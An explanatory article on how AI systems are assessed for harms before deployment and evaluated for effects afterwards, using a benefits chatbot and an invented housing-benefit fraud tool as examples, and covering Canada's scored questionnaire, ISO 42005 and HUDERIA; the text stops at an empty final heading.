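# Impact assessment and impact evaluation of AI systems, before and after deployment

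## What impact assessment and impact evaluation are

An impact assessment of an AI system is a structured forecast, made before deployment, of how the system could affect people, together with measures to reduce the harms. A system is deployed once it starts to affect real decisions or real people. An impact evaluation is a study of a system in use that estimates what the system changed compared with what would have happened without it. Public bodies, companies and researchers carry out both but do not agree on what to call them.

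Nava, an American company that builds digital services for government, developed a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits, for example, for caseworkers in Los Angeles County. The caseworkers help people find out whether they qualify for programmes such as SNAP, the federal food benefit formerly known as food stamps. The chatbot runs on a large language model, software that generates text, and draws its answers from a vetted set of sources. According to *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, the aim is to get more eligible people enrolled, and over $228 billion in benefits goes unclaimed each year.

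Before launch, people can think through whom such a chatbot could harm. For example, a caseworker who passes on a wrong answer about income rules may talk a client out of claiming a benefit, or into misreporting earnings. Nobody can know whether the chatbot helps people claim what they are owed until caseworkers have used it with clients for a while.

### Two distinctions under one pair of names

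In 2020 people were using two phrases, "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment", for four kinds of work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, which the British research institute produced with the charity DataKind UK, separated them:

- A bias audit tests a system for one kind of unfairness, usually from outside and once the system is in use, by comparing what goes in with what comes out.
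- A regulatory inspection checks a whole system against law or other norms, and needs the cooperation of whoever runs it.
- An algorithmic risk assessment examines possible effects on society before the system goes into use.
- An algorithmic impact evaluation examines effects on the people concerned afterwards.

The scheme's "risk assessment" is roughly what most governments now call an impact assessment. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), for example, describes impact assessment as a way to "anticipate the wider effects" of a system on equality, human rights and the environment, among other things. The terms are still not settled, though, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) found no common vocabulary.

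British civil servants use a narrower definition of evaluation, which comes from HM Treasury, the finance ministry. Under the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), an impact evaluation establishes "whether, to what extent, how and why" an intervention brought about its intended impacts. The 2020 scheme separates risk assessment from impact evaluation only by when they are done, and either may cover any kind of effect. The Treasury definition also limits impact evaluation to intended effects.

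Studies differ in whether they happen before or after deployment and in whether they look for harms or intended benefits. These two distinctions are independent, so a study of the chatbot could be any of the four combinations.

Before launch, assessors ask which clients the system could harm. Some possible harms are already documented. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that testers got mixed results when they asked web chatbots about SNAP and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and that the chatbots risked giving wrong information in a confident tone. A Rutgers researcher who worked on SNAP websites warned that technology can shut out vulnerable people, and called for chatbots that work equally well across languages.

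The obvious safeguard is the caseworker, who can catch a bad answer before it reaches the client. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *LLMs in social services* by giving 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about SNAP rules. Of the caseworkers, 31 worked without suggestions and 94 saw a chatbot-style suggestion beside every question, some of them deliberately wrong. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. An assessor who had listed staff review of all answers as a safeguard would need to reconsider it.

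Before launch, officials estimate the benefits, including how many more people would enrol, and whether they justify the cost. The Treasury calls this appraisal. Officials can use the same experiment here, in which caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent right and those who saw suggestions that were 96 to 100 per cent accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. Officials still have to guess how often caseworkers will open the chatbot and how many clients will apply because the advice got better.

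After launch, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work, here the non-profits and agencies) measures harms by counting the clients who were wrongly told they did not qualify. It compares this count with the count for clients whose caseworkers had no chatbot, and looks separately at groups such as older people and people who speak little English.

*Benefits, after launch.* Impact evaluation in the Treasury's sense means finding out whether more eligible clients enrolled than would have done without the chatbot. Nava did part of this with a pilot, a period of limited use with real cases. It ran for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations, and had a comparison group. About 65 per cent of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They sent 14 prompts each on average, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The evidence that it eased the burden on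 caseworkers was inconclusive, because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey. Chen and colleagues do not list enrolment among the outcomes, so it is still not known whether the chatbot got anyone a benefit they would otherwise have missed.

In practice, the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. The British guidance on AI tells evaluators to map unintended consequences as well as intended ones, and HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's central manual on evaluation, now lists "both intended and unintended" outcomes among the things an impact evaluation typically measures. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes impact assessment from risk assessment because an impact assessment weighs benefits as well as harms. If impact assessments and impact evaluations can both cover both kinds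 of effect, it is safer to distinguish them by timing, since an assessment predicts effects before they occur and an evaluation measures them afterwards.

### Where the two practices come from

Impact assessment draws heavily on environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act (1969–70) requires developers to study a project's environmental effects before they get a permit if the project receives federal money or meets certain other criteria (*A relationship and not a thing*, 2022). Agencies also had to reply formally to every public comment on the resulting impact statement, a requirement that *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) links to more open decision-making.

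European data-protection law took up the same idea in Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to assess planned uses of personal data that are likely to put people's rights at high risk. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024) points out that these rights go beyond data protection. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies, and Canada's federal government later required one in the form of an online questionnaire.

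Impact evaluation developed in social policy. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) trace part of its American history in *The Law of Evaluation*. In the 1970s the Ford Foundation and federal agencies backed a new non-profit, MDRC, to test large social programmes with randomised trials, in which people are randomly assigned to take part or not. MDRC was founded on the belief that new programmes, like new drugs, need careful testing. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 then required federal agencies to set goals and report results, and the Evidence Act of 2018 required them to write evaluation plans. The 1993 Act defines programme evaluation as "an assessment" of how far programmes "achieve intended objectives", using one of the two troublesome terms to define the other.

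These histories partly explain why timing and purpose became confused. People who live beside a proposed dam did not ask for it, and its sponsor can be expected to promote the benefits, so the assessment concentrates on harm and has to come before construction. A job-training scheme spends public money on a stated goal, so the evaluator asks whether it reached that goal, which can only be answered later. A benefits chatbot resembles both, because clients did not choose it and it has a goal.

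Other fields used "impact assessment" for studies done after the event, and some still do. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, policy and economic impact assessments often look back at what a measure did. Human rights impact assessments of companies also typically come afterwards, as did the one Facebook commissioned of its role in Myanmar. In international aid, the think tank ODI used the term for monitoring during a project, reviews halfway through and studies after the end. The Bipartisan Policy Center accepts assessments done before or after the event, though it describes AI impact assessments as beginning before the system is in use.

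In computer science, "evaluation" has come to mean any structured test of a system's properties, including laboratory tests with no users. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "evaluation" to match this usage, rather than "assessment", historically the dominant term in the social sciences. *Impact Matters!* (2026) uses "audit" for a method of gathering evidence of an AI project's actual impact.

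The term "impact evaluation" is also ambiguous. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS* explains that some development banks use the term for a check on whether a project met its final objectives, while others use it only for a study that shows the project caused the result. Readers therefore can't tell much about a study from its title. It is more useful to ask when the researchers collected their data and what they compared it with.

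### The counterfactual

The comparison matters because a change that follows a system's introduction may have other causes. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the system. Let Y(1) be a client's outcome (1 if enrolled, 0 if not) when their caseworker has the chatbot, and let Y(0) be the same client's outcome when the caseworker does not. The chatbot's effect on that client is Y(1) − Y(0). An evaluator can observe only one of these outcomes for each client, because the caseworker either had the chatbot or did not.

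Evaluators get round this by comparing averages between people exposed to the system and a comparison group of people who were not. The difference between the two averages has two parts:

difference between groups = average effect on those exposed + gap that would have existed anyway

It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. If the best-run offices adopt it first, their clients would have enrolled at higher rates than other offices' clients even without it. Random assignment removes this difference on average, leaving only differences due to chance. A quasi-experiment tries to remove it with statistical methods.

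Suppose 40 in every 100 eligible clients enrolled before the chatbot was introduced, and 50 in every 100 afterwards. Suppose also that, over the same months, enrolment in similar offices without a chatbot rose from 40 to 47 in every 100 because the state had shortened the application form. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all ten extra enrolments per hundred clients to the chatbot, but the rise in the other offices suggests that it caused only three.

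Sources disagree about whether a comparison group is necessary. Ho and colleagues hold that causal inference requires a control group. The development research service GSDRC, however, lists confusing counterfactuals with control groups among the field's persistent misunderstandings, because the counterfactual is what evaluators are trying to estimate and a control group is one way to estimate it.

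The British guidance also allows evaluation without a comparison group. In its hypothetical example, a government website launches a chatbot two months after an overhaul of the whole site. User satisfaction then rises and calls to the help centre fall. The evaluators collect evidence on each step by which the chatbot might have helped, interview the website team, and look at the timing. Satisfaction improved more after the chatbot than after the overhaul, so they conclude that the chatbot contributed.

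That argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because the overhaul could have taken a few months to have its full effect, and people also stop calling when they give up. According to the guidance, such methods do not aim to put a precise figure on the impact, but that figure is mostly what a department needs to decide whether a chatbot is worth its running costs.

Forecasting is harder still, because Y(1) has not yet happened to anybody when the forecast is made. Good assessors use causal evidence from other studies. The randomised experiment by Gosciak and colleagues shows that suggestions changed caseworkers' answers in a test. It does not show how Nava's chatbot would affect enrolment in Los Angeles, because the suggestions were scripted and the clients were imaginary.

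It also shows how easily a sensible forecast can be wrong. On hard questions, caseworkers without suggestions got 22 per cent right. Those who received only correct suggestions got 65 per cent right, though they could have got 100 per cent by copying them. A forecaster who assumed that staff would follow good advice and spot bad advice would have overestimated the benefit of the suggestions and underestimated the harm.

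| | Impact assessment | Impact evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before deployment, with updates when the system changes | During a pilot or after full roll-out, with planning before launch |
| Question | Whom could the system harm, how, and what would reduce the harm? | What did the system change, for whom, and did it achieve its aim? |
| Evidence | Test results, experience with similar systems, the views of people likely to be affected, expert judgement | Outcomes for people exposed to the system and for a comparison group, measurements from before launch, interviews |
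| Who does it | Usually the developer or the deployer | Usually researchers or government evaluators |
| Product | A record of risks and planned safeguards | An estimate of the effect, with its uncertainty and an explanation |
| Decision served | Whether to deploy, and on what conditions | Whether to continue, change, extend or withdraw the system |

An impact evaluation can check the predictions made in an impact assessment. The *Magenta Book* lists how the results relate to what the appraisal predicted as one of the questions to ask after implementation. An evaluator can answer it only if the appraisal named measurable outcomes.

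### Benchmarks, red-teaming, audits and monitoring

Most of what developers and agencies call testing is neither impact assessment nor impact evaluation. Ho and colleagues classify the main methods by when they usually take place, whether they can show cause and effect, how long a period they cover and how broad their scope is.

| Method | Usual stage | Shows cause and effect? | Period covered | Scope |
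|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Before deployment | No | Short | Narrow |
| Red-teaming | Before deployment | No | Short | Medium |
| AI impact assessment | Before development | No | Medium | Broad |
| Auditing | After deployment | No | Long | Broad |
| Pilots and randomised trials | During a controlled or staged roll-out | Yes | Medium | Broad |
| Quality assurance | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |
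| Performance measurement | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |

The table's only "yes", for pilots, requires something to compare the pilot with. The table has no separate row for quasi-experiments, the design Nava used. It also places impact assessments before development, which is earlier than the Ada Lovelace Institute's "before deployment". An assessment that early can still change the design, but there are no test results to draw on.

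A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Nava's chatbot got 85 per cent of the experiment's questions right. On a separate test of SNAP guidance, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), the best general-purpose model reached 71.7 per cent in June 2026. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had saturated. These scores measure the accuracy of answers, which doesn't necessarily lead to enrolments, because a caseworker may ignore an answer and a client may not apply.

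Newer benchmarks are designed to measure effects on people more directly. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues for testing models in sustained conversations rather than on single replies, but the model's behaviour in those conversations still has to be linked to validated human outcomes.

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points, for instance by trying to make the chatbot invent a rule that its sources do not contain. The weak points they find are hazards. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) distinguishes measures of hazard from measures of harm as people experience it, and observes that most measures are taken far from where harm occurs. Hazards found in red-teaming are useful in an impact assessment, but they do not show how often clients are harmed.

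Audits vary more than one row can show. A bias audit of the chatbot might send it the same question in English and in Spanish and compare the replies, without tracking what happens to any client. But *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that "a system is not yet an impact", and that auditors need data on outcomes more than access to a model's inner workings. An audit that uses outcome data comes close to an impact evaluation, and becomes one when the auditors can estimate what would have happened without the system.

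The table has no row called monitoring, the routine tracking of a system in use. The closest rows are quality assurance, which checks outputs against set standards, and performance measurement, which tracks progress towards goals. Ho and colleagues give an example of how little monitoring can reveal. US Customs and Border Protection runs a targeting system that picks out travellers and cargo as potential threats. Its parent department tracked measures including the system's uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of narcotics seized. The department reported exceeding its target on every measure, but none of them covered accuracy or false alarms.

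The "no" beside quality assurance could change, however. An agency that already has reviewers checking a sample of its caseworkers' answers could switch the chatbot off for a random share of questions. The reviewers would carry on as before, and the difference in error rates between answers given with the chatbot on and off would be an estimate of its effect on errors.

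## How to assess harms before deployment

Assessors of AI systems mostly follow the same steps in the same order, whichever organisation wrote their instructions. They describe the system and the decision it affects, list the people affected, look for ways the system could harm them and rate each harm. They then choose mitigations, or measures to prevent or reduce the harms. Someone with authority decides whether to proceed, change the plan or stop. Finally, the organisation publishes the assessment and sets dates for reviewing it.

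An invented example helps explain the steps. A city pays housing benefit on 40,000 claims a year and wants to buy software that flags likely fraud. The software compares each claim with past cases and gives it a risk score. Investigators examine the 2,000 claims with the highest scores, and the city stops payment on those claims during the investigation, usually for six weeks.

### Describing the system and the people it affects

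The stopped payments matter more to claimants than anything about the software, and an assessor who read only the vendor's documents would miss them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for federal departments, comes with advice on what to find out beforehand, including how the system will assist or replace a person's judgement, who the clients are and what barriers they face. The secretariat also recommends a team that knows the service and its clients as well as the data.

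A good description includes expected numbers. Suppose 400 of the 40,000 claims are fraudulent, and the 2,000 that the software flags include 240 of them. The other 1,760, or 88 per cent of the flagged claims, are honest. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the software finds twelve times as much fraud as random checks, because 2,000 claims picked at random would include about 20 fraudulent claims.

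The list of affected people should include the claimants and people who never use the system, such as children in the household, landlords who get the rent late, and charities that help with appeals. It should also include people who are entitled to the benefit but stop applying because they fear an investigation. The final draft of an international standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines "interested party" broadly enough to include them, as anyone who can "perceive itself to be affected by a decision or activity".

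### Finding the harms

Checklists are the easiest way to start. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) sorts harms into five groups: demeaning portrayals of people, unfair distribution of money or opportunities, worse service for some users, harm to relations between people, and harm to society at large. Such a list keeps assessors from forgetting a whole category and makes assessments easier to compare. But because it is general, it would prompt the city to think about discrimination, and probably not about what happens when a payment stops in the week the rent is due.

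The main argument for workshops is that people with direct experience of a service know about problems that assessors may miss. In San José, California, the city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle to train software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, and tents and vehicles that people were living in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes the community assessment that the research organisation Data & Society ran with the city's privacy office. Many residents feared that the city would use the detections to penalise people rather than find them housing. They asked what the technology was for, which the pilot's designers had not made clear. Workshops take time, though, and the organisers hear only from those who come. The residents who raised concerns in San José were mainly people working for immigrant rights, although the city had also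 contacted organisations representing homeless people.

Staff may keep quiet about what they know when their managers want a project to succeed. In 2007, the psychologist Gary Klein proposed the "premortem" as a remedy. The organiser asks the team to imagine that it is a year after launch and the project has failed badly, and each person writes down why. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can describe problems without seeming disloyal. An investigator in the city's fraud team might write that managers set a target for closed cases and staff stopped checking the flags. The exercise takes an afternoon, but it can only reveal problems that someone in the room already suspects.

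Records of past incidents show what has happened elsewhere, so they are useful when colleagues dismiss a harm as far-fetched. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of those cases and found that 93 per cent involved no fraud. Any city buying a fraud tool should know about that case. But incident records are incomplete, because most incidents come to light through journalists, courts or auditors, and nobody reports it when a person is put off claiming a benefit.

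Other deployers' assessments are also useful. After a pilot of human rights assessments for algorithms, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended better exchange between public bodies, especially where municipalities use the same algorithms.

Language models can now write many harm scenarios quickly. In *AHA!* (2023), Buçinca and colleagues paired each group of affected people with a way the system might misbehave, such as a false alarm, and wrote a short story for each pair with the harm left blank. Crowd workers and a language model then filled in the blanks, producing 4,113 harms across five systems. The combined set was more varied than the set from either source alone. Current models are much stronger than the one used in the study. An assessor also needs to know which harms would occur, which the researchers did not test.

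The nine professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to use such a tool at the start or as a later check. Using it later seems wiser, because people who have just read a long list of machine-written harms may stop looking for others. A city with time for only two methods should probably read the incident records and hold a workshop with claimants, since these are the most likely to reveal harms that its own staff would not think of.

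### Rating the harms and choosing mitigations

Assessors usually rate each harm on four scales: how badly it would hurt one person (severity), how likely it is, how many people it would affect, and how fully and quickly those people could recover.

Suppose the city tests the fraud tool on old cases and finds that it flags 8 per cent of honest claims from people born abroad and 4 per cent of other honest claims. Among 4,400 honest claims from people born abroad, the tool would flag 352, compared with 176 at the 4 per cent rate.

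| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | People affected each year | Reversibility | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest household loses six weeks' benefit during an investigation | High | Almost certain | 1,760 | The office can repay the money but cannot undo an eviction | Keep paying until an investigator finds fraud |
| The software flags honest claimants born abroad at twice the rate of others | Medium | High, from tests on old cases | 176 extra investigations | Partly; the distress and mistrust may last | Remove data that stand in for place of birth, then test again |
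| An investigator treats the flag as proof and wrongly finds fraud | Very high | Low; a guess of 1 in 20 | 88 | Slow, through an appeal | Hide the score, mix in randomly chosen claims and require separate evidence |
| People entitled to the benefit stop claiming out of fear | High | Unknown | Unknown | Poor, if the city does not backdate claims | Explain the checks with help from advice charities, and track applications |

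The rating in the second row is based on a test, the third on a guess and the fourth on almost no evidence. The assessment should record these differences, because a rating looks the same in a table whether it was measured or guessed.

Many organisations score each harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A wrongful finding of fraud (severity 5, likelihood 2) then gets the same 10 points as an annoying extra letter (severity 2, likelihood 5). Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once instead starts with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. By that rule, the city should attend first to wrongful findings and evictions.

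The city can compare the cost of a mitigation with the harm it would prevent. If the benefit is £150 a week, stopping payments during investigations withholds about £1.58 million a year from honest households. Continuing to pay would give the 240 dishonest claimants a further £216,000, some of which the city could recover, so it is fairly clearly the better choice.

Staff review is the mitigation assessors choose most readily, but the experiment with benefits caseworkers showed how weak it can be. The city should not lower the rating for wrongful findings just because an investigator makes the final decision. Hiding the score from investigators and adding randomly selected claims to their caseload gives them less reason to assume guilt.

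### Deciding, publishing and reviewing

The city should write down its conditions for deployment before the results are in, because a team that has spent a year on a project will otherwise find most results acceptable. For example, the city could decide to proceed if payments continue during investigations and the gap between the two groups falls below one percentage point, and to drop the software if two rounds of changes fail to close the gap.

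An assessment has to reach the decision-maker before the decision is made. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, reports that several studies found assessments that were done after the key policy decisions. In some cases, decision-makers never received the results of a health impact assessment because the assessors had not finished it. For purchased software, the useful deadline is when the contract is signed, because changes cost more after that and stopping may cost even more.

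A published assessment should contain the expected numbers and the conditions, so that outsiders can later check them. The city can publish the share of flags that fall on honest people even if it withholds which details of a claim raise its score. Officials often object that publication helps fraudsters, which is a fair reason to withhold those details.

The document should also include review dates. ISO's final draft lists changes that should prompt an organisation to consider reassessment, including new users, new data, changes in the law and expansion to other places. Under the draft, the reassessment should come before the change takes effect. For the fraud tool, it would be reasonable to review the software three months after launch, once a year after that, and whenever the vendor retrains it.

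### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government turned most of this procedure into a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, introduced in 2019, covers any system that departments use to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. Departments must complete the questionnaire and publish the result before using such a system. The current questionnaire, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

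| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether staff can explain it, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: what kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: rights, health, income, environment, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 |
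| Data: personal information, sources, security, quality | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations: who was asked, when, and what they said | 4 | 10 |
| Risk reduction: data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up its risk points to get the raw impact score. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level:

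- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

The deduction can change the level. Suppose the fraud tool has a raw score of 98 points, or 58 per cent, which is level III. With enough mitigation points, the score becomes

58% × 0.85 = 49.3%

and the tool drops to level II. A tool with a raw score of 60 per cent gets 60% × 0.85 = 51%, and stays at level III. A raw score of 59 per cent falls to 50.15, which the published ranges do not assign to either level.

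The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The table shows the main ones as of April 2024. The government has since amended the directive, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the old and new wording side by side.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
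| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | The same, plus published documentation of the system | As level III |
| Human role | Decisions may be fully automated | Decisions may be fully automated | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
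| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments can replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Departments must also explain decisions more fully at higher levels. At level I, they only need to publish an explanation of common results, while at the top levels they must give reasons to each client they refuse a benefit. Duties at every level include consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes, offering a way to challenge decisions and publishing information on how well the system meets its aims.

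If the fraud tool's score fell from 58 to 49.3 per cent, the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system. It could get the deduction through measures that have little to do with wrongful accusations, such as better privacy protection, because the 15 per cent comes off the whole score whatever the mitigations address. A department with 62 of the 77 mitigation points gets the full deduction, while one with 61 gets none.

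The weights can also make the total score a poor measure of the harm to a person. Data questions carry slightly more points than impact questions. A system that scored the maximum for both decision and impact, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 35.5 per cent, which counts as moderate impact. This is an extreme case, because real systems score points in other areas too.

Officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department earns no credit, but for risk questions it makes a system appear safer the less the department knows about it.

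Departments fill in the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and just before the system goes into use, and publish the second version. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. No score requires a department to abandon a project; even at level IV, the decision goes to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

### What the published Canadian assessments contain

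Canadian federal departments have published few assessments. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 in August 2024. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the register.

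More than six years after the requirement began, it is still unknown what share of the systems that needed an assessment received one. Departments may have assessed more than one in twenty of them, because the directive applies only to systems in use that affect decisions about clients, and 44 per cent of the systems in the register were still in development and 86 per cent were for internal use. The register fields that Das and colleagues list do not include whether a system needed an assessment.

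One published assessment covers a system similar to the invented fraud tool. Employment and Social Development Canada uses machine learning to find Employment Insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can skip them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system give it a raw score of 30 points and put it at level I, which requires no peer review and no notice to clients. One safeguard in the assessment is that officers will do the recalculation if a client asks about the file, but a client who has not been told about the system has little reason to ask.

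The quality of the documents is also in doubt. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied the assessment of a system that sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity and automatically confirms that some applicants are eligible. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The department reported bias tests, audit trails and logs of cases where staff overrode the system, but repeatedly noted that these materials were not public. The department also gave little detail on which features of an application the system used. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* similarly criticizes an assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, in which officials answered yes or no to "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" with no room to explain.

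The visa system scored level II, and the department rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications and approves eligibility, while officers make every refusal. Das and colleagues compared this rating with applicants' posts on Reddit. Applicants wrote about waits that had grown from around 210 days to over 390, job offers that would expire, and, in one case, parents denied a visa to visit their pregnant daughter.

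These posts show that waiting harms applicants. They cannot show that the sorting system caused any delay or refusal, and only about 5 per cent of the posts collected concerned temporary visas. But a system that decides which files move quickly could plausibly make some people wait longer, and an assessor who read the forum for an afternoon would have had reason to examine that risk.

### Three designs that rely on judgement

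ISO (2025) published the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 as guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The definition of interested parties above comes from its final draft. An organisation sets its own thresholds for "sensitive" uses, decides who approves the result, and records benefits as well as harms, including harms from foreseeable misuse. The organisation may use a short version of the assessment to decide which systems need a full one. The standard contains no scoring formula or list of required safeguards.

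This flexibility lets a hospital and a games company use the same standard, but it also means that outsiders can infer little about how strict an organisation has been from the fact that it followed the standard. The city could choose a high threshold and conclude that the fraud tool needs no full assessment. Canada's form is cruder, but a department cannot move the boundary between level II and level III.

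In November 2024, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first look for risk factors in the system's setting to decide how thorough to be. They consult the people affected, rate each possible effect by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and write a mitigation plan that they revisit over the system's life. Like ISO's standard, HUDERIA is voluntary.

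Unlike the other methods, HUDERIA ties each harm to a right. In the city's assessment, a stopped payment would count as an interference with the right to social security, and a finding of fraud based on a score that nobody can explain would involve the right to a fair hearing. This is useful because existing law already sets out when a government may interfere with rights. The method also covers harms to institutions, which a list of affected individuals can miss. But it requires more legal knowledge than most software teams have, and a small council would probably need outside help.

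The Ada Lovelace Institute designed an impact assessment for health data that gives the affected public a more direct role. It worked with the NHS AI Lab, a unit in England's health service, and the assessment is for developers who wanted access to a planned national collection of medical scans. The applicant first writes down the possible harms and benefits of its project. A panel of patients and members of the public then questions the applicant in a workshop, and the applicant revises the assessment. A data access committee reads the revised assessment when it decides whether to release the scans, and the assessment is later published.

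The applicant has a strong reason to take the panel seriously, since it could be denied the data if its assessment is poor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on this work to argue that assessments are a useful tool for accountability, and discusses what needs to be settled before they are used more widely. The design depends on a gatekeeper who can withhold something the applicant wants. A city that buys its own fraud software is both applicant and gatekeeper, so it would have to give someone else, such as the elected council, the power to refuse.

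### Self-assessment, routine and the meaning of "impact"

Critics' most common complaint is that the organisation that wants the system also judges it. The AI Now Institute anticipated this in its 2018 proposal, under which agencies would assess their own systems but also give outside researchers access, tell the public about a system before buying it, and invite comments. People could challenge an inadequate assessment. Canada adopted self-assessment and publication, and added peer review for systems at level II and above. Its directive lets clients challenge a decision but not the assessment of the system behind it.

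Peer review only partly fills the gap. In the visa case, the National Research Council mainly reviewed the modelling, not how officers made decisions. It praised the system's simple decision tree for its transparency but recommended experiments with more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Although the reviewers were competent and independent, their review did not focus on what applicants cared about.

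Andrew Selbst, a law professor, offers the main defence of self-assessment in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argues that regulators need developers' cooperation because only the people who build a system know enough about it to assess it. That seems right for the technical parts, but it is much less convincing for the effects on claimants, who usually know more about those effects than the developer does.

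Selbst also argues that firms will interpret a duty to assess harms in ways that protect profit and limit liability, which makes early attention to harm hard to achieve in the short term. Staff may learn to produce a document that satisfies the lawyers. He still favours the requirement because policymakers can learn how companies make decisions from even imperfect documents, and writing them may gradually change what engineers regard as their job.

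In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues report on 107 assessments they conducted with staff who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large online company. They warn that assessments could become less useful because the industry has no common standard for them.

San José residents had already raised fears about the pilot's detection of tents and lived-in vehicles when *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. After a public outcry, the city dropped those targets and turned to road safety, a priority that residents had named in the assessment. Young and Kneese conclude that assessments rarely contain anything that compels an organisation to act, and that organisations often respond more to political backlash than to documented concerns.

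Young and Kneese also report benefits that a count of changed decisions would miss. The assessment slowed the project, and contact with residents made city staff more sensitive to public concerns. City staff told them that an assessment held in public, or published earlier, could have answered some of the newspaper's points. The city also had an alternative ready when the pressure came, which may also have mattered, though one case cannot show how much. They advise future assessors to report directly to senior decision-makers and to publish early findings.

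Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and found that people with authority decide what counts as an impact by agreeing on what to measure. The measure then stands in for the harm, so organisations may choose quantities that are easy to handle but poorly reflect what people suffer.

A research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that might require its face recognition system to be no more than 10 per cent less accurate for young Black women than for older white men. A system could meet that target and still repeatedly misidentify the same people, and the accuracy figure would not measure their distress or the money they lost. Canada's questionnaire has a similar weakness. The visa assessment covered rights, privacy and data at length, but applicants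 worried about waiting.

Metcalf and colleagues do not dispute that assessors need measures, but they want the people affected to help choose them, so that each measure is as close as possible to the harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) lists "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate components of an assessment process, which helps to keep measured impacts distinct from the harms themselves. For the fraud tool, the city can count the honest claims flagged using its own computer records. To learn how many of those households missed a rent payment, it would have to ask them, and claimants in a workshop would probably insist that it did.

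## How to prepare the evaluation before launch

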